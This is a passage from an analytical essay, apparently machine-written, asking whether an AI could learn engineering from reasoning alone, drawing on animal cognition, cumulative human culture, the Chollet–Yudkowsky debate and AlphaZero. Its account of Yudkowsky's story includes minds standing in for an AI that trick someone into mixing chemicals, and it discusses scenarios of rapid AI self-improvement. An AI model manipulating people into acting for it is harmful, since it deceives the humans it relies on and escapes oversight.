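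Training bees to demonstrate the solution was also difficult. They would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it, and the training took about two days. Each of 15 untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to 13 hours, and five learned to open the box without getting a reward for the first step. All five had demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in a single movement. Another five bees had demonstrators that made two separate pushes, and none of them learned. Bridges and colleagues suggest squeezing nearly merged the two steps into one, so an observer could connect the whole action with the sugar.

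Both experiments show that a learner can acquire from others what it did not discover alone. But in both cases people designed the box and taught the demonstrators the solution, so the animals passed on something that no animal had found. Demonstration is also limited because an animal can copy only what it sees. Nobody can use gestures to teach the design of an amplifier to someone who has no words for current or voltage.

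An AI trained on text does not have this handicap. Pretraining is a way of learning from others, and it covers more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. What the model can learn this way still depends on what people have discovered and written down. If its training text has nothing on a subject, it needs someone to supply the knowledge, for example by putting a manual in the prompt, just as the chimpanzees needed a demonstrator.

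### Unsuitable bodies

Suppose that dolphins could reason and talk as well as people, but still had flippers and lived in the sea. They could not keep a fire going underwater, so they could not smelt metal to make wire, lathes or precision tools. They could push and pull things on the shore, perhaps with seaweed ropes and many dolphins working together, but even tying a stone to a stick would be extremely difficult with a snout. They might find ingenious ways around some of these problems over thousands of years. If they did not, a human visitor might find no machines in the sea and wrongly conclude that dolphins were stupid.

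Suppose an engineer lectured to dolphins through an underwater loudspeaker. A clever dolphin could learn circuit theory, design an amplifier and dictate the plans, but someone with hands would have to build it. Like Newton back in the seventeenth century, the dolphin would have the knowledge but not the means to use it. The lack of hands might have prevented dolphins from discovering electricity, but it would not prevent them from learning about it.

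Real dolphins may be held back by their bodies, but chimpanzees have hands, and crows can bend wire and fit tubes together with their beaks and feet. Something else must explain why chimpanzees and crows don't build advanced tools.

In an essay on why he thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible, Chollet argues that intelligence is always specialised. He imagines a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubts that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. He says a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and that it needs these expectations to take control of a body.

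Yudkowsky answers Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He says nobody knows whether the brain's movement areas are permanently limited to a human body or merely start with a preference for one. He compares the two possibilities to rules for predicting a biased coin. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. The other starts at 0.73, as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already come up, but adjusts after every toss. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, the first rule stays wrong forever, while the second falls to about 0.13 after 1,000 tosses and keeps falling toward 0.07.

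Yudkowsky's main reply is that people do not have to rely on those brain areas alone. He would expect a group of people controlling an octopus-like robot from a console to learn by deliberate thought and practice, as they learn to drive cars and fly planes. They could also write a machine-learning program to work the arms for them. People have even walked on the Moon, though evolution did nothing to prepare them for it.

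Both men could be right, because they describe different cases. Chollet describes a newborn with no teacher, no language and only a few days to live, while Yudkowsky describes educated adults with a safe place to sit. The newborn would learn no engineering in an octopus's body, but a newborn in a human body knows none either, and would not survive a few days alone. The octopus example shows that a capable brain needs a body it can control and time to learn. It is not evidence that a brain with both couldn't learn engineering.

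An AI has the dolphin's problem with hardware, which machines or people must build and test for it, but hardly at all with software.

### No accumulated knowledge and no motive

Animals also start almost from nothing in each generation. Many use tools, but Vinding thinks only humans keep improving their ancestors' inventions. Bridges and colleagues describe some possible exceptions. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream, and within a decade other macaques were washing theirs in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste. New Caledonian crows make several designs of leaf tool, which also seem to have a single origin. Even if these are examples of cumulative culture, the improvements are far smaller than those made in a century of work on transistors.

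The lack of inherited knowledge would explain much of the difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer, but not why chimpanzees never began to accumulate any. An AI lacks inherited knowledge of a subject only when its developers leave that subject out of the training text.

Finally, animals may not want what engineering can give them, as a chimpanzee has no use for a transistor. Bridges and colleagues suggest that wild bumblebees may lack cumulative culture simply because they have neither the opportunity nor the need for it, since a bee is unlikely to come across a flower that opens in two steps. The rooks that bent wire had an ability with no obvious use in the wild.

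Motivation also makes the experiments harder to interpret. In one study that van Leeuwen and colleagues discuss, wild chimpanzees made about 100 visits over more than a year to places where researchers had left nuts and stones, and none learned to crack the nuts. Critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. That explanation doesn't work for the box in Zambia, because the chimpanzees there tried hard enough to tear off the lid.

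A lack of motive is easy to fix in an AI, because developers can reward a model for writing working programs and users can ask for them. The bees, by contrast, lost interest whenever the sugar ran low, and the researchers had to lure them back with boxes that were already open.

### What the comparison establishes

Chimpanzees are intelligent but cannot do engineering. This shows that some levels of intelligence are not enough, so the argument "it is intelligent, so it can design machines" is missing a premise. But a higher level might still be enough. Water at sea level does not boil when heated to 20, 50 or 80 degrees, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that heat cannot boil water.

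The comparison with water assumes that intelligence, like temperature, has a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this assumption. They point out that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on it, because a quantity can't grow exponentially if its values can't be ordered. If they are right that there is no single scale, a machine could beat chimpanzees at chess, arithmetic and vocabulary and still lack whatever allowed people to learn engineering.

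The comparison with animals therefore cannot show what a machine with greater abilities could do. Humans are the only known example above Hall's threshold, and even they built no electronics for nearly all of their history, although they had hands, language and brains much like those of modern engineers.

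## What human technology owes to inherited knowledge

Humans are a stronger test than chimpanzees because people clearly can do engineering. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but electronics, counted from the first vacuum tubes, has existed for only about 120 years, or 0.04% of that time.

A later starting date makes little difference. Behaviourally modern humans were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago, and electronics has existed for only 0.17% of the time since then. Both percentages are shares of time. The share of human lives that have overlapped with electronics is much larger, because far more people are alive now than in any prehistoric century.

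Evolution could not have given people a new talent for circuits in 120 years, which is only about five generations. According to *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), human intelligence has not changed much. The paper distinguishes intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology.

If brains stayed much the same, the difference must lie mostly in what was available for people to learn from. Cumulative culture is knowledge built up over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent. Researchers agree that humans have it, but disagree about how much the individual mind contributes to it.

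### The case against the lone inventor

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that people may be cleverer than other animals, but nobody is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. Survival there requires tailored caribou-skin clothes, a snow house, a lamp that burns seal fat, a harpoon and a bow.

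The bow alone is a serious engineering problem, since it must be powerful enough to kill a caribou from a distance. Elsewhere people made long bows from springy woods such as yew, but the Inuit of the region had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they had to make short ones. A short bow bends more sharply, so thickening it to add power makes it likely to break. Inuit bowyers therefore made the limbs thin and wide, and curved them forwards to store more energy. Because wood, horn and antler withstand squeezing better than stretching, they also lashed a web of sinew along the back of the bow, the side that stretches when the archer draws.

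Sir John Franklin's expedition spent the winter of 1846 trapped in the ice at King William Island. It had a select crew, three years' food and an extensive library. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

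The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test of what intelligence can do alone than Franklin's men, who may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food and whose group was far larger than the small ones the Inuit lived in. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit, who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears and bows. The survivors remembered these things and needed them, but for about 40 years they could not work out how to make them. They took them up again as soon as other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island around 1862.

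Boyd and colleagues think that such tools develop by small steps. Near a reasonably good design, about half of all small random changes are improvements, while large changes seldom are. A hunter who copies the best bow in the camp starts from what earlier bowyers got right, without needing to know why it works. He may copy its thickness, taper and the way its maker plaited the sinew, even though only the plaiting made a difference.

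Some improvements are accidents. In 1824 a West Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to steady his kayak so that he could shoot from it, and fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made poor copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where they turned out to steady the kayak. Over the next 50 years, other small changes turned the plate into the modern kayak keel.

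Copying makes a group more capable only if it also leads to better information, as when each generation improves the bow it inherits. In the models that Boyd and colleagues describe, copiers do well while they are rare, because they get good information without the work of finding it. As they multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and what they learn is more often out of date. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than those who learn for themselves, and the group is then no better adapted than if nobody had copied.

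### Pinker's case for reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the individual mind more credit. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that humans live by reasoning about cause and effect, cooperating, and sharing what they know through language. People can devise a new trap or weapon within a lifetime, while other species need many generations to evolve new defences.

Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö people of the Amazon. The hunters had smoked a burrow and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them then tore down a vine, tied a knot in the end and pushed it into the burrow. He twirled it while the others put their ears to the ground to hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo on the first try. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of the reasoning behind the hunt and improvised the rest.

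He therefore accepts that people inherit knowledge. He points out that people can teach fishing without losing the skill, whereas they lose a fish by giving it away. Boyd and colleagues think the average human probably reasons better than the average chimpanzee. The two sides disagree about where improvements come from and whether the people who make them understand what they are doing. Boyd and colleagues cite Fijian women who share taboos against eating certain toxic fish during pregnancy but give quite different explanations for the taboos.

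Pinker also tries to explain how a mind that evolved for hunting can do science. He says that science does not come naturally and that most people's intuitive physics is closer to medieval theory than to Newton's. People manage it by extending ideas about space and force to abstract subjects. A light "goes" from green to red much as a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, and a student can similarly think of a variable as moving between values. Pinker concludes that some humans were able to invent the parts of modern knowledge and that all can learn them. Even this account, the more favourable to the individual, puts learning electronics within almost anyone's reach, but not inventing it.

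### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd, ran an experiment in Lille to test whether a device could improve without its users understanding it any better. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a one-metre track. Students could set the weight on each spoke at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. A wheel speeds up more easily when its weights are close to the axle, and uneven placement can give it a better start.

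The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Afterwards, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, and the maximum was about 154. The average score for understanding was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the last. In 14 further chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other worse, and mainly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

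François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, two researchers in Lyon, doubted the result. In *The elephant in the room*, they argue that research on cumulative technology has concentrated on social skills such as teaching and imitation and neglected people's ability to reason about physical objects. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they noticed that the Lille test offered three answers: the first wheel, the second wheel, or no difference. The third was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time, which would have hidden some of what they knew. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

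In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. They kept the ten pairs of wheel pictures, without the "no difference" answer, and also marked each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. Wheel speeds rose again, and the theories improved over the first four generations. People who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels, but scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to either theory marks or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

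After these repeats, the claim that people can improve a device without understanding it any better looks much weaker than it did in 2019. But the finding that people improve on what they inherit held up in all three cities. Högberg and colleagues note that the participants all started with some physics they had learned at school.

A device with four sliders is also a poor model of electronics. Trial and error can make a lot of progress when there are 20,000 possible wheels, but a circuit with many parts has vastly more possible arrangements, and almost none of them do anything useful. Understanding matters most when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique blindly can keep succeeding while conditions stay the same, but will often need to know why it works once the usual materials run out.

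People can also learn from a finished object by taking it apart. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, participants made and improved baskets without a teacher, which the researchers attribute to the participants' reasoning about causes. The researchers add that working backwards from an object becomes less plausible as its construction gets harder to see.

### One man and a toaster

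In 2009 Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He began by taking apart the cheapest one he could find, which had cost £3.94. Usborne (2009), in *How to make a toaster*, reports that it contained 404 parts made from at least 36 materials. Thwaites later put the number of materials he would need for a true likeness at nearly 100, according to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009). He settled for five:

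- **Iron**, for the grill. Thwaites followed a fifteenth-century smelting method, using a chimney pot and a leaf blower, and got a lump that shattered under the hammer. He then found a 2001 patent for smelting iron ore with microwaves, and wore out three microwave ovens making enough metal.
- **Plastic**, for the case. BP would not let him collect a jug of crude oil from a North Sea rig, and a plastic he made from potatoes fell apart. In the end he melted down a baby seat and a tub that someone had dumped.
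- **Copper**, for the wires and the pins of the plug. He carried home water from an old mine in Wales and extracted the metal with mains electricity.
- **Nickel**, for the heating element. The nearest mine he could find was in Siberia, so he melted down Canadian coins.
- **Mica**, to hold the element. He cut it out of a Scottish hillside with a penknife.

The work took nine months and cost £1,187.54, and the finished toaster had 28 parts. When Thwaites first plugged it in, it ran for about half a second before the element melted.

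Thwaites had far more help than an early human would have. He could read, consult experts in mining and recycling, and study a working toaster. He also used other people's coins, microwaves and electricity. He could usually find out how to do a job but lacked the equipment, ingredients or practice. In Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* (2009), he says the fifteenth-century method is about the level of technology a person can manage alone, though he thinks he would have got it to work with a few more tries.

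The company that sold the original toaster did not need any one person who could do all this, because miners, chemists, toolmakers and electrical engineers each know part of the process. Much of what they know came from earlier generations. In Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*, Thwaites said the main lesson was how much people depend on each other and on "vast numbers of people now dead".

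### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's 2017 essay uses this dependence as an argument against an intelligence explosion. He writes that human intelligence is largely "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", in books, mathematics, computers and the internet. A person with great potential born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Children who grow up in the wild, away from human culture, do not develop human intelligence. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, which suggests to Chollet that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do.

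Chollet argues that no individual could build a superhuman AI, though civilisation as a whole may do so eventually. By the same reasoning, a superhuman AI could not build a greater one by itself. It would contribute to a process of improvement that civilisation began long ago. He thinks this process proceeds at a roughly steady pace because bottlenecks keep appearing.

MIRI published Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply to the essay. On children raised in the wild, he says that evolution could count on babies having people around them, so the brain may need company to develop, just as the visual cortex needs light. This does not show how much of human ability is stored in our surroundings, or whether an engineer could build a mind that depended less on its surroundings.

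He replies that exceptional people have brains of the same design as everyone else's. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Even Einstein could not have had much mental machinery that other people lacked, and his brain was not 100 times the normal size. The limits of the cleverest humans are therefore weak evidence about a machine with a different design.

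Yudkowsky's main example against the power of civilisation is the game of Go. People built up their knowledge of it over generations, and he accepts that no human could have reinvented that knowledge alone and beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, did both in three days. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online. He argues that people combine their abilities inefficiently because speech is slow and every newborn has to start learning from scratch. An AI could be larger and faster and would have neither problem.

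On the steady pace, he points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees that science has not sped up in recent history, but he blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified AI.

Yudkowsky is right that one mind can outdo a civilisation at something, because AlphaGo Zero did so at Go. But Go is an unusually favourable subject. Its rules are short and complete, and the program could play millions of games inside a computer without observing anything else. Nobody can learn how iron ore behaves through self-play. A simulator would help, but people would first have to put their knowledge of iron into it. Software is closer to Go, since a machine can run a program at once to see whether it works.

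Kasparov is an even weaker example. He had studied chess since childhood and knew the openings that generations of players had worked out, so he drew on a good deal of inherited knowledge. His win shows that one well-taught mind can beat a crowd, but not what an untaught mind could do.

Chollet's claim about the past is well supported. No single person invented electronics, and a genius born 10,000 years ago would not have built a radio. But to apply this to AI, he has to assume that an AI would be limited by its surroundings as a single person is.

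### An AI with the inheritance and one without

A language model trained on a large share of human writing begins with much of what civilisation has recorded. Thwaites had to track down an old smelting book and a patent, then telephone experts about everything else. A model may already have learned from texts on smelting, plastics, nickel and mica, so it can hold more inherited knowledge than any one person. This breadth could also help it invent, since Boyd and colleagues observe that great insights often come from combining parts of different technical traditions. Developers can also preserve the knowledge more easily by keeping copies of the model, whereas the Polar Inuit lost the kayak when the people who could make one died.

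The usefulness of inherited knowledge depends on what it includes. Franklin's men had a library but starved because they lacked knowledge that the Netsilik had. Talkie's pre-1931 text could have taught it about vacuum tubes but not transistors, and no model can read about skills that nobody wrote down. A model may also learn people's mistakes, and half-right ideas could narrow what it tries, as they did for the students who inherited a theory about only one feature of the wheel.

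An AI with no inherited knowledge would be much more like an early human. If it were only as intelligent as a person, there would be no reason to expect it to invent electronics in a lifetime, because humans took roughly 300,000 years to do so. Greater intelligence would presumably shorten that time, but no one can tell from human history by how much.

Speed would help too. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than people do, which could fit 300,000 years of thinking into about 110 days. It could also work with copies of itself, so it would not have to invent everything alone. But ore would take as long to melt as it did for Thwaites, and the AI would have to wait for the metal to cool before finding out whether it would shatter.

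## What can be worked out by thought and what must be observed

An advanced AI could work out some engineering knowledge by reasoning alone. Other engineering knowledge follows from the laws of physics, but only after an enormous amount of calculation. The rest consists of conventions and measured facts, which nobody can deduce.

### Three kinds of engineering knowledge

Mathematics and the theory of computation require only reasoning. For example, Newton could have proved in 1690 that six comparisons, each between two numbers, aren't always enough to sort five different numbers. The numbers could start in any of 120 orders, but six comparisons have at most 64 possible sets of results.

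Physicists know the equation that governs electrons, and in principle they could calculate from it whether a crystal conducts electricity. But electrons affect one another, so the calculation has to cover every combination of their positions. With 28 electrons and only ten possible positions along each of three dimensions, a table of every combination would have 10^84 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead and check them against measurements. A more intelligent machine might find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they could be.

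Conventions can't be derived by thought alone. Python marks a comment with a hash sign and C++ with two slashes, and either language could have used the other's symbol. Many facts about materials must also be observed, because they depend on the history of a particular sample. Thwaites, the student who built a toaster from raw materials, found out that his first lump of iron was brittle by hitting it. Even with a perfect theory of iron, he could not have deduced what impurities it contained.

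### The processor with unknown codes

Even a convention that contains very little information can be impossible to work out by reasoning alone. For example, a processor might have 256 basic operations, such as adding two numbers or storing a result in memory. Each operation has its own code from 0 to 255, and a program is a string of these codes. An AI could understand all 256 operations without knowing which code stands for which operation.

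There are 256! (256 × 255 × ... × 1) possible assignments, or roughly 10^507. If they are all equally likely, identifying the right one takes log2(256!), or about 1,684 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. No intelligence can deduce the assignment, because every possibility fits the machine's information equally well. But a manual could supply the answer in about 210 bytes, roughly the length of two ordinary sentences.

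If the machine had no manual but could use the processor, it could run each code and watch what happened. If each trial revealed the operation, 255 trials would be enough, since the last code would match the one remaining operation. Intelligence would help more if the designers had followed a pattern, such as giving similar operations neighbouring codes. Some assignments would then be more likely than others, and the machine would need fewer than 1,684 bits.

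### Why every learner needs assumptions

To use a pattern, a learner has to guess how it continues. Most people who see 2, 4, 8 expect 16, because they assume that the numbers double. But the formula n² − n + 2 gives the same first three numbers and then 14. The data fit both rules, so to choose between them the learner must already prefer some kinds of explanation to others, and these preferences are called its inductive bias.

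The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that all learners predict unseen cases equally well on average if every possible outcome is equally likely. Suppose a box has three switches and a lamp. The switches have eight possible settings, and a learner has seen whether the lamp lights for five of them. There are eight possible combinations of results for the other three. If all eight are equally likely, any learner will on average predict 1.5 of the three results correctly. This is true of a highly intelligent learner, one that tosses a coin, and one that always predicts the opposite of what the pattern suggests.

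Chollet cites this theorem in his essay against the intelligence explosion as proof that no intelligence is truly general. Yudkowsky correctly replies that the real world is not a random choice from all possible worlds. If all eight outcomes are equally likely, what the lamp did for five settings is no evidence about the other three. Hardly any real device works like that, and whoever wired the box probably did it in a fairly simple way.

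The theorem applies in full to the processor codes, because every assignment in that example is equally likely by stipulation. A machine that had learned 200 of the codes would still have only a 1 in 56 chance of guessing the next one. The theorem shows that real learners need assumptions that suit their world, but not that they need a different set for each branch of engineering.

### An ideal learner that prefers simplicity

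In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed one set of assumptions for every world whose workings a computer could reproduce. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of ones and zeros, which could encode any observations, in four steps:

1. Consider every program that could produce such a sequence.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), much as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does with environments.
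3. Discard the programs that contradict the observations so far.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next observation according to their weights.

Solomonoff proved a limit on how wrong these predictions can be:

Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

Here μ is the true probability that the next observation is a one, M is the learner's estimate of it, and E is the expected value. Σ sums over all predictions, however long the sequence continues. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process behind the observations, and ln 2 / 2 is about 0.347.

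If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total expected squared error is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 contributes 0.25, so the learner should expect no more than 1,386 errors of that size, even if it makes predictions forever. If the process also involves the processor's code table, the program may need another 1,684 bits, which raises the limit on the total by about 584. Even an ideal learner makes mistakes about arbitrary facts until it has seen them.

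No computer can carry out the procedure, because no general method can determine which programs would eventually produce the right sequence. The bound also sets no time by which the errors will stop. It covers only the observations the learner receives, so a machine that never saw the processor run would learn nothing about its codes.

### Hall's argument on both sides

Hall uses inductive bias to argue against universality, his term for the ability to improve oneself without limit. He reasons that a learner needs a strong bias to learn fast, but that this bias restricts what it can learn and makes it likely to get stuck on an explanation that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall. Any usable learner would therefore have limited generality.

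He supports this with the history of AI up to 2007. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while more general programs gained new knowledge only when people programmed it in. Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to what researchers wanted, but they also stopped making progress. This evidence is weaker now, because developers use the same pretraining procedure to teach a language model cookery, law and programming.

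On the other side, Hall points out that Solomonoff induction can detect any regularity in its data. He admits that this is only suggestive, since nobody can compute Solomonoff induction, but he sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He thinks this rules out any proof that learning machines must stop at some fixed level. That may be so, but having no barrier in principle helps a builder little if each improvement requires a thousand times as much computing.

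Hall prefers a different answer to the bias argument. Individual scientists often have the wrong bias and never get the right insight, but a scientific community can try many biases until one matches some part of reality. He adds that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can also build one that emulates such a community. A group of AIs could therefore escape assumptions that would trap a single AI. But the group would have to test its assumptions to find out which were better, and for a new material this means an experiment.

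### How little data a superior mind might need

Yudkowsky thinks that people greatly overestimate how much observation a very intelligent mind would need. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. Read as ones and zeros, the changes form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each cell. The whole grid of 4,194,304 bits takes about a month and a half to arrive.

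After years of work, two theories remain. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes according to fixed rules. To guard against theories that only fit known data, researchers show bright students the first 32 rows and check how well their ideas predict the other 224. Ten years later, a second grid fits the five-dimensional theory but not the automaton. The third contains information about acceleration, so people have to make major revisions to the theory. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

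In the story, the people stand for an AI and the slow, dim aliens who send the grids stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the theory it thought most likely.

He accepts that, on average, one more bit of data can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The first limit is loose, since a single grid contains enough bits for about 2,490 of the processor's code tables. The second is stricter for an engineer, because a video of an apple could be a million frames long and still give no information about the codes.

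### Objections to the falling apple

The most detailed reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, written by a computational physicist in 2023. He agrees that the first frames would be very informative. From two pictures of a slightly rotated apple, an AI could work out that it was seeing solid objects in three dimensions, and from a third it could begin to think about acceleration. Later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

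His main objection is that the frames do not contain the evidence needed to identify the right theory. Newton's law implies that two apples attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other, because the attraction is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Someone who knew only the video would do better to suppose that objects simply accelerate downwards. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to assume that there was an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple.

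Henry Cavendish eventually measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit and from starlight that bent as it passed the Sun. The physicist thinks an AI with the same information could have reached the same laws much faster than people did, but not without the experiments.

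He also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass and asks how an AI might deduce relativity from them. He later reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made by software that includes neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

A commenter answers that general relativity's equation may be about as simple as Newton's, even though the theory is much harder to simulate. If so, both laws would fit the apple, and a mind that prefers simple laws would have no reason to rank Newton's far ahead.

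This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, who wrote only that the AI would consider the theory. The physicist, who took him to mean that the AI would give the theory a fairly high probability, acknowledges that other readings are possible. But an engineer needs more than a list of candidate theories. A satellite designer has to know which theory of gravity is right, and a bridge designer has to know how strong the steel is, which can't be worked out from either theory.

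The story supports the physicist. Before the people can build anything in the aliens' world, they get access to the aliens' internet and read a handful of physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had." They also spend about a century on the aliens' equivalent of protein folding and then trick someone into mixing the chemicals. Their intelligence lets them do much more with the results, but the aliens had to run the experiments.

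A simulated alien message shows how much people can work out from data. An artist composed the message, a European spacecraft at Mars transmitted it, and three observatories on Earth received it. According to Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded ‘Alien’ Signal From Mars*, a father and daughter decoded it after about a year, but people still disagree about what it means. Anyone could find the structure by studying the signal, but the meaning depended partly on what the artist had in mind.

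### Expertise and feedback

A machine with the right theory would still need skill in using it. Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats expertise as a store of mental representations, learned structures that let a person see at once what matters in a situation and what to do about it. Novices have to reason through all the options, and often do badly because they don't know which facts are relevant.

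One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant sensed that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. He could not explain his decision at the time, and at first attributed it to extrasensory perception. He had unconsciously compared the fire with what he had learned to expect from a normal one.

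People build these representations through practice, but only if they get feedback. Weather forecasters become experts because they repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn whether they were right. Sotala reports that in fields with poor feedback, experienced people may be hardly better than beginners.

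This matters for engineering, where feedback varies widely. A programmer can run a new function in a second, but the designer of a dam may wait decades for a serious flood to test it. Sotala draws on the work of the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who counts engineering among the professions that lack the objective measures of performance needed for the most effective kind of practice.

Some critics argue that an AI would have to learn slowly, because knowledge requires interacting with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that recorded material can also provide feedback. Strong chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They cover up a grandmaster's next move, try to predict it, and then check. An AI could do the same with an enormous number of records at once. Language models are pretrained in a similar way, by predicting the next word in a text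 and using the actual word as the correction.

He thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security with little outside interaction beyond finding the relevant material. Physics would probably need new experiments. But an AI could start with the subjects it could learn fastest, and use programming and theoretical computer science to improve its own algorithms. He concludes that the need for interaction would not necessarily slow its learning much, and that nobody can rule out a rapid rise in its abilities. The speed of that rise would depend on improvements in hardware and algorithms, and it could be very fast if improving a roughly human-level machine only required making it larger, without new ideas.

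His argument is strongest for skills that people have already recorded in detail. An AI that read a thousand reports on bridges could predict how each bridge performed and check its predictions against the reports, but it would have no report to check against for a bridge made of a new material.

### Learning chess from the rules

Games are a good test of how far a machine can get without such records. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), the blogger Alexander Kruel asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess "starting with nothing but the rules". He thought that learning by induction alone would require unlimited computing power, and that efficient learners depend on slow feedback from their surroundings. If no program could learn to play chess well from the rules alone, it was hard to believe that one could work out engineering from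 general principles.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero did what Kruel had asked for. It began with a neural network with random weights, which estimated from a position which moves were promising and who would win. AlphaZero used these estimates to search possible continuations, chose a move, and played on against itself to the end of the game. It then adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the results of the search and the game. The better network improved the next search, which produced stronger games to learn from.

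AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero had learned which lines of play were worth examining, which is close to what Sotala means by expertise.

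The same design also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10^47 possible positions and shogi about 10^71, so the program could not have succeeded by listing them. In Go it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero despite having less built-in knowledge of the game, since it made no use of the board's symmetry.

A commenter on Kruel's post points out that a program has now done what he asked, depending on what "teach itself" means. Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did have special training. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play shogi. The result shows that a learner doesn't always need human examples or slow feedback from the outside world, but it is not evidence that a general intelligence would learn chess unprompted.

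As with Go, the method works because the rules are complete and playing another game takes only a little more computation. The rules of chess are a convention, like the processor's codes, so AlphaZero could not have deduced how a knight moves. But once DeepMind had supplied the rules, everything else about good play followed from them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

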